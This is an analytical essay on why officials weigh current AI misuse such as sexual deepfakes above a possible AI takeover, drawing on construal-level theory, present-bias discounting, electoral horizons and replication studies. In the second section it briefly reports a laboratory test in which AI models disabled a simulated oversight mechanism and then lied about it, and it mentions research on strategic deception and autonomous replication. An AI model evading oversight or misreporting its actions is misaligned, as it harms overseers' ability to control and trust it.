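# Psychological distance, present bias and election cycles in how officials weigh AI harms

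## The explanation and the claims it depends on

Psychological distance is how far removed an event feels from oneself, here and now. The idea goes back more than fifty years, to the psychologist Kurt Lewin, and climate researchers in particular have used it to explain why people put off acting on a slow threat. It is also one proposed explanation for why officials often treat the misuse of existing AI systems as a concrete problem and a future AI takeover as an abstract one. On this account, people picture distant harms abstractly and discount them, and short electoral and budget cycles push officials further in the same direction. Officials could have their priorities right or wrong whether or not this explanation is true.

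### Two briefings

A junior minister might have two briefings to read before lunch. One is about sexual deepfakes, fake intimate images of real people that anyone can now make with free or cheap tools. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which draws on experts from more than 30 countries, collects the kind of figures this briefing would contain. About 15% of UK adults say they have seen deepfake pornographic images. In a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, 2.2% said that someone had made intimate images of them without their consent. Schools have reported pupils using "nudify" apps on photographs of their classmates, most of them girls.

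The other briefing is about a possible AI takeover some years away, and it relies on a different sort of evidence. In one laboratory test that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers told AI models to achieve a goal "at all costs". Models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. Some experts think such behaviour could eventually lead to human extinction. Others find that implausible because they expect that AI systems will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The minister can probably name a victim of the deepfakes and an offence to put in a bill, whereas the takeover has no victims yet and no agreed date.

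Deployed-model misuse means people using already available AI systems for harms such as fraud, sexual deepfakes or cyberattacks. An AI takeover is a future in which AI systems act against human intentions and gain power that people cannot take back. Official documents seldom use the word "takeover", and their nearest term is "loss of control". Bengio and colleagues define this as one or more AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader definition, under which developers have lost control once they can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. Many failures that are nothing like a takeover would meet that definition, so a poll or statute about "loss of control" may concern something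 much milder.

The two harms also differ in more than their dates. Misuse has a human culprit, and a takeover may have none.

### Distance, abstraction and delay

An event can be far from a person in four ways: when it happens, where, to whom, and how likely it is. Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman, the psychologists behind the main theory in this field, call these time, space, social distance and hypotheticality in *Construal-level theory of psychological distance* (2010). The four tend to increase together. Events in the far future, for instance, usually also feel less certain, as Wang, Hurlstone and colleagues note in *Construal Level Theory and Psychological Distancing*, a primer on the theory and its use for environmental problems.

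Construal level is how abstractly or concretely a person pictures something. A high-level construal keeps only the gist, while a low-level one includes many particulars. In an example from Trope and Liberman's earlier paper, *Temporal Construal* (2003), a researcher can think of the same afternoon's work as "advancing science" or as typing in the data collected that morning. The level is a property of the person's mental picture and can change from one minute to the next. The minister can think of deepfakes abstractly, as "declining trust in media", and of a takeover concretely, as one AI agent copying itself to a rented server on a Tuesday night while the person on call is asleep.

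According to construal-level theory, greater psychological distance makes people picture things more abstractly, which then affects their judgments and choices. Trope and Liberman trace this to a habit of thinking about far-off things in outline, which people learn because details usually become available only as an event gets close, and decisions can often wait until then. People overgeneralise the habit, thinking in outline about a distant event even when they have the same information about it as about a near one, and even when they cannot postpone or reverse the decision. This overgeneralisation matters a great deal for AI, because without it the theory would amount to the observation that people know less about the future.

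Delay can also lower the weight people give a harm, independently of abstraction. Discounting means giving a future cost or benefit less weight the later it comes. In an example from Wang and colleagues, most people would take $100 today over $120 in a year. Present bias is additional weight on costs and benefits that fall now, on top of steady discounting. If both payments are pushed back by ten years, a steady discounter who preferred the $100 still prefers it, because the payments are still one year apart. A person whose first choice came from present bias may well switch to the $120, because neither payment is immediate any more. Research generally finds that discounting is steep at first and flatter later, though the exact formulas differ in what they imply for policy.

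Uncertainty lowers the weight further. People tend to prefer a small, certain benefit to a large, uncertain one, and Wang and colleagues point out that giving something up now for a distant benefit is less appealing because the benefit is both delayed and uncertain. Some of this is prudence rather than bias, since anyone who multiplies a loss by its probability will give less weight to a less likely loss.

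The last concept, the electoral horizon, has little to do with psychology. It is the time to the next election, after which results no longer help or hurt an official at that vote. Suppose the minister faces voters in two years and a testing regime for advanced AI needs three years to set up. Those three years are its lead time, the time between adopting a protective measure and its taking effect. The minister would face the costs and complaints before the vote, but the protection would come after it. A deepfake law might produce its first conviction within eighteen months, before the vote. So even a minister who pictures a takeover in full detail and does not discount the future at all has a reason to do the deepfake law first.

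### Where the two harms fall on the four dimensions

The difference in time is easy to see. Sexual deepfakes are happening now, and monthly reports of incidents involving AI-generated content have risen sharply since 2021 in a database kept by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. An AI takeover lies in the future, and experts cannot say how far off it is.

The two harms differ just as clearly in how likely they seem. The minister doesn't need persuading that deepfakes exist, even if the minister's own chance of appearing in one is small. Experts disagree about the probability of an AI takeover, and a person who hears competent people call an event implausible will naturally think of it as somewhat distant.

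Spatial distance is less clear. A deepfake can surface at a school in the minister's own constituency, but its maker may be untraceable and the company behind the app may be abroad. A takeover has no location, and though the minister may imagine it starting in a data centre on another continent, an irreversible seizure of power would affect the constituency too.

The social dimension of psychological distance partly reverses the usual account. Sexual deepfakes overwhelmingly target women and girls, so a male minister may think of the victims as other people. An AI takeover would harm him, his family and everyone who votes for him, though that may or may not make it feel close. Wang and colleagues write that some people find the global effects of climate change as personal and immediate as local ones, because they identify strongly with humanity as a whole. For others, they write, talk of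 global effects makes the problem feel more distant, as something that happens to other people in other places.

If psychological distance explains why a takeover feels remote, most of that distance must come from time and perceived likelihood. A takeover need not be distant spatially or socially, so describing it simply as "more distant" is too broad.

Some of the remoteness may also come from a lack of precedent, which falls outside the four dimensions because an unprecedented event could still happen tomorrow and nearby. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), written by advocates trying to mobilise the public on AI, calls the risks of a takeover "unprecedented and quite abstract" and argues that people engage poorly with dangers they cannot relate to their own lives. It also attributes the poor engagement to people avoiding reminders of their own death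 and underestimating exponential growth. In its message test with 1,063 people, existential risk did worse than every other theme, a result that distance and fear of death could explain equally well.

### Five claims

The explanation is really five claims, and they can fail separately.

1. Distance makes people picture harms abstractly. The evidence that bears on this comes from laboratory experiments that change only the distance of an event and then measure how abstractly people describe it. It is already in doubt: Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*, tested it on 11,775 people and found little or no effect.

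2. Abstract picturing, or delay itself, lowers support for action. Here the relevant evidence is message experiments, in which researchers make a risk feel closer for some randomly chosen people and then ask everyone what they would support, together with experiments on how people trade sooner against later.

3. The same holds for elected officials. Only studies of politicians can show this.

4. Elections and budgets strengthen the effect. Spending records can test it, above all where the same kind of official decides at different points in the electoral cycle, or where some officials cannot stand again.

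5. Shorter capability timelines weaken it. A capability timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. The evidence would be surveys and experiments that vary the forecast, and the record of what governments did as forecasts shortened.

Construal-level theory does not support treating the first two claims as one, though much writing on climate communication has done so. According to *“Proximising” climate change reconsidered*, which reports two experiments, the theory implies that bringing a problem closer should change what people base their decisions on, but should not in itself make them more willing to act. Participants who took a distant view of climate change relied more on their scepticism when they judged the risk and decided what to support, while those who took a close view relied more on fear. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026)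 found a similar gap between how close a risk feels and attitudes to policy, using risks unrelated to AI. Their participants co-wrote stories about their own lives under a cut in science funding or a cyberattack on satellites. Both made the risk feel closer by about the same amount, but attitudes to policy changed strongly only for the satellite attack.

The part of the second claim about delay can be true even if the first claim is false. If people discount later harms however vividly they picture them, then abstraction is not part of the explanation, but most of the rest still holds.

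The explanation needs evidence about officials themselves because, unlike most people, they have advisers, decide in committees, and in some cases are paid to worry about the long run. Most of what researchers know about attitudes to AI risk concerns the public. For example, a University of Zurich summary of work by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) describes three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, who worried more about immediate AI risks such as job loss and discrimination than about AI threatening humanity. Politicians are probably not wholly different, but that is a guess.

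The claim about elections can be true even if all the psychological claims are false, because voters who reward only what they can see by polling day give officials enough reason to neglect later harms. An official responding to that incentive may behave the same way as one with present bias, but the remedies differ, since a vivid briefing does not change the electoral calendar.

A forecast of shorter timelines makes a takeover seem closer in time and perhaps, because the dimensions of psychological distance are linked, more likely too. It has little effect on an official who accepts that very capable AI will arrive in three years but expects it to follow instructions. A forecast that brings the danger within the electoral horizon may also leave too few years for the protective measure to work, so an official who finally feels the urgency finds less worth doing.

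### The evidence problem

These claims are hard to test outside the laboratory because researchers have documented misuse far better than takeover, and an official who simply followed the evidence would also act on misuse first. A preference for acting on deepfakes first is therefore not, by itself, evidence of a psychological effect.

Bengio and colleagues describe the evidence as uneven. It is robust for harms from AI-generated media, but for risks that may come with future abilities it consists of modelling, controlled laboratory studies and theory. Even for sexual deepfakes, which already have victims, most of the evidence comes from incident databases, and there are few systematic measurements, partly because victims are reluctant to come forward.

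Uuk and colleagues have reviewed the other half most carefully. They assessed 19 studies of eight properties that could lead to loss of control, such as strategic deception and autonomous replication. For each study, they asked whether it measured what it set out to measure, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its findings would carry over to real use. No study did well on the last question. Their overall verdict is "weakly plausible", which they use as a grade for the evidence, not an estimate of probability. The studies covered systems available up to mid-2025, so they leave out the stronger models released since.

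The evidence on loss of control may always be somewhat weak, because a realistic test for the most dangerous properties could itself be irresponsible to run. Uuk and colleagues therefore warn that loss of control may look less well evidenced than risks with simpler causes, even where the danger is comparable, and that applying the same standard of proof to both is not neutral. They also advise regulators not to divert resources from risks with stronger evidence, so an official could cite the paper either to support action on loss of control or to put other risks first.

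The problem is awkward for the psychological explanation because likelihood is one of the four dimensions of psychological distance. Weak evidence makes a takeover seem less likely, and an event that seems less likely is by definition more distant. If all of that counts as psychological distance, the explanation cannot fail, because every sensible response to thin evidence will confirm it. The explanation has content only if it means that distance leads officials to give a harm less weight than the evidence warrants.

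A fair test would give two groups of officials the same briefing on AI takeover, with the same findings and stated probability, and change only the year in which takeover is predicted. Neither group should be allowed to defer the decision, because waiting for better evidence is often a reasonable response to a later danger. Real budgets and statutes rarely allow this comparison. The closest available case may be a future harm with a human culprit, such as novices using AI to build biological weapons. In 2025 several AI developers added safeguards against that when their tests could not rule it out, without waiting for a case, though as companies they had no election to face.

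## What the theories predict about near and distant harms

If two briefings on AI takeover differed only in the predicted year, construal-level theory implies that officials would judge the later takeover by different features, not that they would care less about it. This can even favour a policy against a distant harm. Present bias predicts neglect more firmly, but it distinguishes only between harms happening now and all later ones, so it groups next year's harm with the next decade's.

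### Purpose and practicality

Trope and Liberman distinguish the desirability of an action, which is the value of its end state, from its feasibility, which is how easy or hard that end state is to reach. Desirability concerns why a person acts, and feasibility concerns how. Because the "why" is more abstract, their theory predicts that desirability will weigh more in decisions about the distant future and feasibility more in decisions about next week.

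In one test, students at Tel Aviv University chose two assignments for a psychology course, one to begin at once and another to begin nine weeks later. Some assignments had readings in Hebrew, the students' own language, and others had readings in English. Some had an interesting topic, such as romantic love, and others a dull one, such as the history of social psychology. Students chose ease over interest for the immediate assignment but tended to choose interest over ease for the later one, even though they would have a week to finish either.

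In another study, people planned how many hours they would spend on various activities, either in the coming week or in a week a year away. They planned 67.5 hours for the coming week and 81.5 for the distant one. For the coming week, people who planned more academic work planned less of everything else. For the distant week, the two were unrelated, as if time spent on one activity would not reduce the time left for others.

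A minister who thinks like these students will be drawn to a testing regime for advanced AI that starts in five years by its purpose, and will give little thought to which agency should run it or what else the same money has to pay for. If the regime starts next month, the minister will focus on those practical questions. So the theory predicts ambitious promises about the far future with few details, which is a different failing from neglect.

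Trope and Liberman hold that distance makes an option more attractive when its gist is more appealing than its details, and less attractive when the details are more appealing. "Helping another person" sounds better than giving a dollar to a homeless person in the New York subway late at night, so the same act should appeal more when it is a year away than when it is imminent. They also expect people's values and ideologies to guide plans for the distant future more than plans for the near future, which depend more on the specifics of the situation.

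Abstract thinking can favour principles and long-term goals. *Harnessing Our Inner Angels and Demons* (Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman, 2008), a review of research on conflicts between what people want to do and what they feel they should do, cites several experiments that link abstract thinking to the more far-sighted choice. Thinking about health in general, for example, may help a person choose a salad. By the same reasoning, thinking about whether humans will keep control of AI should make an official more likely to fund a safeguard.

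Trope and Liberman's evidence on gambling is especially hard to reconcile with the idea that psychological distance explains the neglect of AI takeover. Participants bid for 20 gambles whose chances of winning ran from 10% to 90%. When they would play the same day, they bid most for a high chance of a small prize. When they would play two months later, they bid most for a low chance of a large prize. Distance made the size of the prize matter more and its probability matter less. Sceptics think an AI takeover is improbable, but nobody thinks it would be a small harm. If the gambling result also holds for losses, people should give more weight to a small chance of catastrophe, relative to a likely but limited harm, when both are further in the future. It may not hold, since participants were bidding for money they hoped to win. But when people imagined a bad day, they expected a worse one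 a year from now than tomorrow, which suggests that it might.

Any decision about prevention also involves two dates, the date of the harm and the date the measure takes effect, and arguments about psychological distance often confuse them. In the experiments above, the whole option was either near or distant. A law against AI takeover that takes effect this year has immediate drawbacks but addresses a distant harm. The minister can picture the drawbacks in detail, down to the names of the companies that will complain, but can picture the harm only in general terms. Construal-level theory does not settle whether the minister will then give the drawbacks more weight than the harm.

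### From "abstract" to "ignored"

Even if officials picture a harm abstractly, concluding that they ignore it requires several further assumptions. Each could be wrong, though none is absurd.

For distance to dull emotion about a harm, the gist of the harm has to move people less than its details would. This is plausible for sexual deepfakes, where an account of one girl's week at school moves most readers more than the phrase "declining trust in media" does. It is less obvious for AI takeover, because the gist is that people lose control of their future for good, while the details concern servers and access permissions. Trope and Liberman accept that emotion usually attaches to concrete particulars, which is probably the best reason to think that distance dulls it. But they found an exception when students chose short films to put themselves in a good mood. How funny a film was mattered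 more to students choosing for a later date, because being funny was the point of watching it. Fear of a takeover might likewise survive distance in people for whom the fear is central to the subject.

Abstract thinking would also have to make the harm seem less likely, and there is direct evidence for this link. Wakslak and Trope (2009), in *The Effect of Construal Level on Subjective Probability Estimates*, put people into an abstract or a concrete frame of mind and then asked them to judge probabilities, such as how likely a man called Jack was to find a credit-card offer in his mail. One way to create these frames of mind is to have people name either a broader category for an everyday item ("plant" for "flower") or a particular kind of it ("rose"). People in the abstract frame of mind gave lower probabilities, even when the warm-up exercise had nothing to do with the events. Wakslak,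 Trope and colleagues (2006), in *Seeing the Forest When Entry Is Unlikely*, had already found the reverse link, with people sorting objects into broader categories when an event was improbable. Together, the findings suggest a loop in which people think about an improbable event more abstractly, which makes it seem even less likely.

Lermer, Streicher and colleagues (2016), in *Thinking Concretely Increases the Perceived Likelihood of Risks*, asked 93 students and alumni of a Bavarian university to estimate the chance that a person in Germany would die from each of 12 causes within a year. As expected, the concrete thinkers gave higher estimates than the abstract thinkers. But all the groups tended to overestimate the causes that kill one person in 100,000 or fewer, and on most of these the abstract thinkers came closest to the official statistics. The researchers also tested professional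 risk managers. Thinking concretely seemed to improve the managers' estimates of common dangers, but thinking abstractly did not improve their estimates of the rarest ones.

This makes such results harder to apply to AI. A lower estimate counts as neglect only if the true probability is higher, and no official statistics give the probability of AI takeover. An official who thinks about takeover abstractly could be complacent or just less easily frightened.

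The lower estimate must then change the decision. Here the theory allows for two opposing effects, because distance made people pay less attention to probability in the gambling experiments. A distant takeover might seem less likely to the minister, but the minister might also give less weight to how likely it is. The theory does not predict which effect is larger.

The prediction also depends on officials still thinking about the harm abstractly when they decide. Construals shift easily, so Wang and colleagues warn against treating them as stable beliefs about risk. Organisations can also make people consider the details early. Trope and Liberman mention practice talks, practice exams and simulated interviews, which make people treat a distant event as if it were near. An emergency exercise could do the same for a ministry.

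How officials weigh two harms also depends on whether they consider them separately or together. Milkman and colleagues review experiments in which people favoured the more emotionally appealing option when they judged each on its own, but the more consequential one when they judged both together. For example, wildlife charities drew more support than human health charities when people considered each appeal separately, and less when they considered them side by side. A minister who reads two briefings one after the other is judging them almost separately. In a budget round, where units compete for the same money, the more vivid harm should have less influence.

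All this assumes that distance makes people think abstractly, but the results of Calderon and colleagues have put that assumption in doubt.

### What present bias separates

In the classical economic model of discounting, which Paul Samuelson set out in 1937, a person multiplies a benefit t years away by δ^t, where δ (delta) is usually slightly below one. If δ is 0.95, a benefit next year counts for 95% of its size and a benefit in ten years for about 60%. The calculation doesn't depend on how the person pictures the benefit. *Measuring Time Preferences* (Cohen, Ericson and colleagues, 2019) shows that people who discount this way stick to their plans because the relative weight of two benefits depends only on the time between them.

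The economist David Laibson's 1997 model of present bias, known as quasi-hyperbolic discounting, adds a second number, β (beta). A benefit that comes now keeps its full value, and the value of a benefit t years away is multiplied by βδ^t. If β is 0.7 and δ is still 0.95, next year's benefit counts for 66.5% of its full value and the benefit in ten years for about 42%. These two numbers are enough to reproduce the steep early drop and the gentler decline after it.

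β affects only the comparison between harm happening now and later harm, so it is not a general measure of short-sightedness. It reduces the weight of a harm next year and a harm in ten years by the same 30%, so it cancels out when the two are compared. With or without present bias, the harm in ten years counts for 63% as much as the same harm next year. Present bias may help to explain why an official would rather stop a fraud under way today than prevent a future harm, but it can't explain why the official would rather prevent next year's cyberattack than a takeover in ten years' time.

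Even the advantage that β gives to action on deployed-model misuse is smaller than it looks, because it depends on when the benefit of acting arrives. A deepfake law passed today protects few people immediately. If the police need training and the courts need cases, most of the protection comes next year or later, and β discounts it just as it discounts protection against a takeover. Only a measure that works at once, such as getting a site taken offline that afternoon, avoids this discount.

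It is also unclear how long "now" lasts. In one film-rental experiment that Milkman and colleagues describe, people who chose each film on the day they would rent it picked more lowbrow films than people who chose all their films in advance, so the present lasted about a day. If an official's present is that short, nearly all the benefits of legislation lie in the future, and β reduces them by about the same proportion for every law. β still affects how a law's benefits compare with its costs, because costs often fall in the present.

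The δ part of the formula may also fit AI takeover badly. Research that Trope and Liberman review found that people discount losses less steeply than gains and large sums less steeply than small ones, so $1,000 keeps a larger share of its value over a delay than $10 does. Dread can also make a bad event weigh more while people wait for it. A takeover would be an enormous loss, and some people dread it, so these findings imply that people would discount it less than an ordinary delayed payment.

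The numbers here and in the next example are illustrative, but not extreme. Milkman and colleagues cite an estimate, based on Americans' retirement wealth, in which a dollar next year is worth 53 cents today, a steeper drop than the one to 66.5 cents used here. But Cohen and colleagues report that measures of time preference almost always explain less than 5% of the differences between people in economic behaviour that involves trade-offs between sooner and later. They doubt this will ever improve much, because so much else goes into complex choices. Knowing a minister's β would probably not help much in predicting how the minister will treat a particular bill.

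### An election and a lead time

Suppose a measure requires an official to spend 10 units of money and goodwill now and avoids an expected harm of 20 units. The 20 units already account for the harm's probability and are the same whatever its date, so only the timing changes. The official discounts with β = 0.7 and δ = 0.95, faces an election in two years, and gives half weight to results after the election.

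If the harm would come in one year, avoiding it is worth 20 × 0.7 × 0.95 = 13.3 today. That is more than the cost, so the official acts. If the harm would come in ten years, avoiding it is worth 20 × 0.7 × 0.95^10 × 0.5 = 4.2 today. That is less than the cost, so the official does not act.

Suppose the capability timeline shortens, and forecasters move the harm from year 10 to year 3. Its value rises only from 4.2 to 6.0, and the official still does not act. If they then move it to year 1.5, its value jumps to 13.0 because the harm now comes before the vote, and the official acts.

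The table gives the value of avoiding the harm with and without present bias and the election. The official acts when that value is above 10.

| When the harm would come | Steady discounting only | With present bias | With the election but no present bias | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 19.0 | 13.3 | 19.0 | 13.3 |
| Year 1.5 | 18.5 | 13.0 | 18.5 | 13.0 |
| Year 3 | 17.1 | 12.0 | 8.6 | 6.0 |
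| Year 10 | 12.0 | 8.4 | 6.0 | 4.2 |

Only the election prevents action on the harm in year 3. A present-biased official with no voters to face would act on it, and on any other harm less than about six and a half years away. For the harm in year 10, present bias and the election are each enough to prevent action, so an observer who saw only the inaction could not tell which was responsible, or whether both were.

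The result is sensitive to both the half weight and the 20 units. An official who gave results after the election five-sixths of their value would just about act on the harm in year 3. If the expected harm in year 10 were about 48 units instead of 20, avoiding it would be worth 10 today after every deduction. That is 2.4 times as much harm, and people who fear a takeover think it would be worse than other harms by a far larger factor. An official who shared their view of its size and probability, and who gained in proportion to the harm avoided, would act despite present bias and the election. So if officials do not act, impatience alone is unlikely to be the reason. They may think a takeover very improbable, or they may expect voters not to reward them more for preventing a larger disaster.

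The example so far assumes that the measure works from the day it passes. If it instead takes two years to take effect, it comes six months too late to prevent the harm at year 1.5, so the 13.0 falls to zero. The measure can still prevent the harm at year 3, but that harm comes after the election. Changing the forecast date would then not influence this official, because the measure can only prevent harms after year 2, and those all come after the election.

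A shorter timeline helps only if the harm falls after the lead time and before the election. For this official, the lead time and the electoral horizon are equally long, so no harm can meet both conditions. An official who has just won a five-year term has a three-year interval between the lead time and the election, and avoiding a harm at year 3 is worth the full 12.0. Cutting the lead time to six months would give the original official an interval of eighteen months. Governments can shorten the lead time by hiring testers or drafting emergency powers in advance, which can matter as much as a new forecast.

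Forecasts rarely give a single date, which softens the jump at the election. An official who thinks the harm is equally likely to come in year 1.5 or year 10, and has a measure that works at once, would average 13.0 and 4.2 to get 8.6, just below the cost. With the two-year lead time, the average drops to 2.1 because the measure would come too late for a harm in year 1.5. Real politicians may not weigh results like this, and the example shows only what follows if they do.

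### Accepting a duty and postponing it

Without the election, avoiding the harm in year 10 is worth 8.4 to the official today, so the official rejects a duty that costs 10 now. If the duty takes effect next year instead, its cost of 10 counts as 6.65 today, which is less than 8.4, and the official accepts it.

A year later the cost is immediate, so it counts as 10 again. The harm is now nine years away, and the value of avoiding it has risen slightly, to 8.8. The official postpones the duty, although nobody has learned anything new about the harm or the cost. A steady discounter would have gone through with it, because that person would value avoiding the harm at 12.0 against a cost of 9.5 in the first year, and at 12.6 against a cost of 10 in the second.

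The delay can continue even as the harm gets closer. When the harm is six years away, avoiding it is worth 10.3, so the duty is worth carrying out even at full cost. But putting it off for another year lowers the cost to 6.65 and seems to lose nothing. An official who believes each time that they will act next year can keep delaying until less time remains than the measure needs.

David Hume described much the same pattern in 1738, in a passage that Cohen and colleagues quote. When he thought about something a year away, he always resolved to prefer the greater good, but as the time approached, "a new inclination to the present good springs up". His account also anticipates construal-level theory, because he attributes the resolution to distance, which hides small differences and leaves only the general qualities of good and evil in view.

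Todd Rogers and Max Bazerman tested the accepting half of the pattern. In *Future lock-in* (2008), they studied choices that people feel they should make but do not want to. They identified such policies either by asking people how strongly they felt they should support each one and how strongly they wanted to, or by describing the conflict and having people classify the policy themselves. The policies included raising the price of petrol to reduce pollution, limiting fishing in a way that would make seafood more expensive, and moving a participant's company to a place that would suit its profits but not the participant.

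According to Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Help People Do the Right Thing*, the work consisted of four studies with more than 900 participants. In the petrol study, the researchers told half the participants that the law was still a few years off and the other half that it would start as soon as possible. The later start got more support. Milkman and colleagues, two of whom ran the original experiments, attribute part of the difference to how people pictured the policy. People associated a distant price rise more with cutting pollution, and an imminent one more with paying extra for petrol.

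Both theories can explain this result. On the β-δ account, people discount a burden once it is delayed because it is no longer immediate. On Trope and Liberman's account, delay makes people give more weight to the law's purpose and less to its inconvenience. Timing may not fully explain the effect, however. *Future lock-in* reports that it can arise even when the structure of the choice stays the same. Trope and Liberman also found shifts that no formula based on dates can produce. In one example, people compared a radio with good sound and a poor clock to one with poor sound and a good clock. They preferred the good sound more strongly when choosing for the distant future, even though the sound and the clock would arrive together.

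These experiments are odd support for the psychological explanation of official neglect, because where abstract thinking had an effect, it made people more willing to accept a costly policy with long-run benefits. The experiments also compared support for near and distant start dates without following anyone until the costs arrived, when people might fail to follow through. Evidence about follow-through comes mostly from consumers. Milkman and colleagues describe gym members who pay for unlimited visits and then go so seldom that paying per visit would have been cheaper. Postponed AI duties look like the same behaviour, though lobbying or unfinished preparation could equally explain them.

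Milkman and colleagues nevertheless advise lawmakers to delay the start dates of far-sighted policies to win support for them. They give the example of a fuel-efficiency standard that takes effect in seven years, and note that the delay also lets drivers get more use out of the cars they already own. The advice works only if the choice is not reversed later, and Rogers, in Stanford Social Innovation Review, speaks of "binding choices". Some people want to bind themselves. A bank in the Philippines offered former clients a savings account that they could not draw on until they reached a date or savings goal they chose. Of those offered the account, 28% took it, and the whole group saved 81% more over a year than people who were not offered it.

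Laibson (2015) analyses a person who foresees this weakness and must decide beforehand whether to impose binding deadlines on later selves. A legislature can bind itself less firmly than a saver with a locked account, because it can usually amend the duty with another vote, and the affected companies can ask for that vote throughout the delay. Robin Hanson, in Overcoming Bias' *Beware Commitment*, points out that people are also reluctant to sign contracts that would hold them to their ideals, even to lose weight. He takes Rogers and Bazerman's results as a sign that people voice ideals about the far future but act practically up close. If he is right, strong support for a duty that starts in three years may be a poor guide to how many of its supporters will defend it in the third year.

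Offering a later start can also draw people away from an immediate one. Reiff, Dai and colleagues (2023) note that earlier experiments, including Rogers and Bazerman's, offered each person only one start time, either now or later. In a field experiment with more than 5,000 university employees who were not paying into their retirement plan, some could only accept or decline saving immediately, while others could also choose to start within the next several months. UCLA Anderson Review reports that 7.5% of the first group agreed to start immediately, compared with 5.6% of the second. Legislators can usually choose between an early and a later start, because an opponent of the early one can propose a delay. A minister who would have accepted a duty this year if the only alternative were to reject it can then vote for the later date and still claim to have acted.

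## Laboratory tests of whether distance makes thinking abstract

Construal-level theory's predictions about officials assume that distance alone makes people think more abstractly. Most published experiments support this assumption, but most were small. When Calderon and colleagues repeated two of the best-known experiments with thousands of participants, very little of the effect remained.

### Locking a door tomorrow or next year

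The usual measure of abstract thinking is the Behavior Identification Form, a questionnaire that the psychologists Robin Vallacher and Daniel Wegner published in 1989. It lists 25 everyday activities and offers a concrete and an abstract description of each. For "locking a door", the choices are "putting a key in the lock" and "securing the house". A person's score is the number of abstract descriptions they choose.

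In 1998 Liberman and Trope asked 32 people about 19 of these activities. They left out six, including voting, that they thought didn't suit their participants. Some people imagined doing the activities tomorrow and others next year. Those thinking about next year chose more abstract descriptions.

Kentaro Fujita and colleagues also tested spatial distance in 2006. They asked 68 students in New York to imagine having moved to a new apartment, either just outside the city (under 3 miles away) or just outside Los Angeles (over 3,000 miles away). The students then chose descriptions for 13 activities in the new apartment, and those who imagined the Los Angeles move chose more abstract descriptions.

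Psychologists often express the size of such a difference as d, the gap between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much people within a group differ from one another. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. Calderon and colleagues calculate a d of 0.92 for the time experiment and 0.55 for the apartment experiment. A d of 0.92 means that if one person were picked at random from each group, the person thinking about next year would have the more abstract score about 74% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

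Both estimates are very imprecise because the experiments were small. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true values that fit the data, runs from 0.18 to 1.66 for time and from 0.06 to 1.03 for space.

The questionnaire helps to separate the effect of distance from the effect of ignorance, though it may seem unrelated to AI policy. People know as much about locking a door next year as about locking one tomorrow, so if they still describe the task more abstractly when it is a year away, the cause must be the distance.

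### The published record

*The Effects of Psychological Distance on Abstraction* (Soderberg, Callahan and colleagues, 2015) combined 125 studies of this kind, which used several measures of abstract thinking besides the questionnaire. In one study, students at New York University described a video in more abstract language when they believed it came from the university's Florence campus than when they believed it came from Manhattan. The average effect across the studies was about medium, at 0.475 on a scale almost identical to d.

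Some of the checks were reassuring. Researchers with no connection to Trope and Liberman found effects as large as those found by the two founders' current and former lab members. The effects did not shrink over the years, and they were similar for all four kinds of distance. But they were significantly smaller in studies done online than in studies done in person.

The main worry is publication bias. Studies that find no significant effect often go unpublished, and the small studies that are published tend to overestimate the effect, because a small study reaches statistical significance only if it finds a large difference between groups. With two groups of 16, the observed difference (d) must be above roughly 0.72 standard deviations. Calderon and colleagues put the median sample in this literature at 70 people, and with two groups of 35 the threshold is about 0.48. A typical study therefore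 could not have reported a significant effect much smaller than the average that Soderberg and colleagues found, whatever the true effect was.

Soderberg and colleagues found signs of publication bias. A standard correction, which added 39 hypothetical "missing" studies, lowered the average effect to 0.30. They did not treat this lower figure as the better one. They argued that the correction can overshoot when studies really do differ from one another, and that imprecise questionnaires make effects look smaller than they are, which would offset some of the bias. They also calculated that it would take 15,202 unpublished studies with no effect to make the average statistically insignificant. But that calculation assumes the published results are accurate, and it concerns only whether the average is above zero, which is a much weaker claim than a medium effect.

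In *Publication bias in research on construal level theory* (2024), Maier, Bartoš and colleagues reanalysed the same data with newer methods of correcting for bias. Calderon and colleagues report that the corrected estimate of the direct effect of distance on abstraction was close to zero. Maier and colleagues also found far more positive results than studies with so little statistical power (the chance of detecting a real effect) should produce. If each of many studies has a 30% chance of detecting a real effect, about 70% of them should miss it, so a literature in which nearly all succeed is probably missing some failures.

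The psychologist Ulrich Schimmack, in *Construal Level Theory is Bullshit*, reached a similar conclusion from 3,970 test results in 200 articles. He estimated that only 14% of the tests these researchers ran should have been significant. His method is crude because it also counted tests unrelated to the theory, and he begins by saying that he knows nothing about the theory. But in the same blog post he predicted that a multi-lab project that had not yet collected any data would find an effect size (d) below 0.2.

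Statistical corrections can't settle how large the effect is, because two competent teams analyzed the same set of studies and one found a medium effect while the other found almost none. Only new, larger experiments could show which estimate is closer to the truth.

### Repeating the experiments

*Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), presented in Budapest that June at the conference of the Society for the Improvement of Psychological Science, repeated 20 randomly chosen published studies with samples 2.5 times as large, for a total of 6,513 people. Nineteen failed to replicate, and the average effect was a correlation of less than 0.10 (a d of less than about 0.2). The random choice rules out the suspicion that the researchers picked easy targets. However, the audit is a conference abstract that doesn't list the studies, so it is unclear how many measured abstract thinking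 itself and how many measured some later judgment or choice.

The multi-lab project tested only abstract thinking. Calderon and colleagues submitted their plan to a journal in October 2020 and published the results in April 2026. The paper was a registered report, in which reviewers examine the design before the researchers collect data. This makes it much harder to change the analysis afterwards or drop a disappointing result.

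The team first explicitly asked people to imagine events in abstract or concrete terms, and tested whether five common measures, given on a computer, detected the difference. Only the Behavior Identification Form worked as intended, and the difference it detected was large (d = 1.42). The questionnaire should therefore have been able to detect any large effect of distance on this kind of abstraction.

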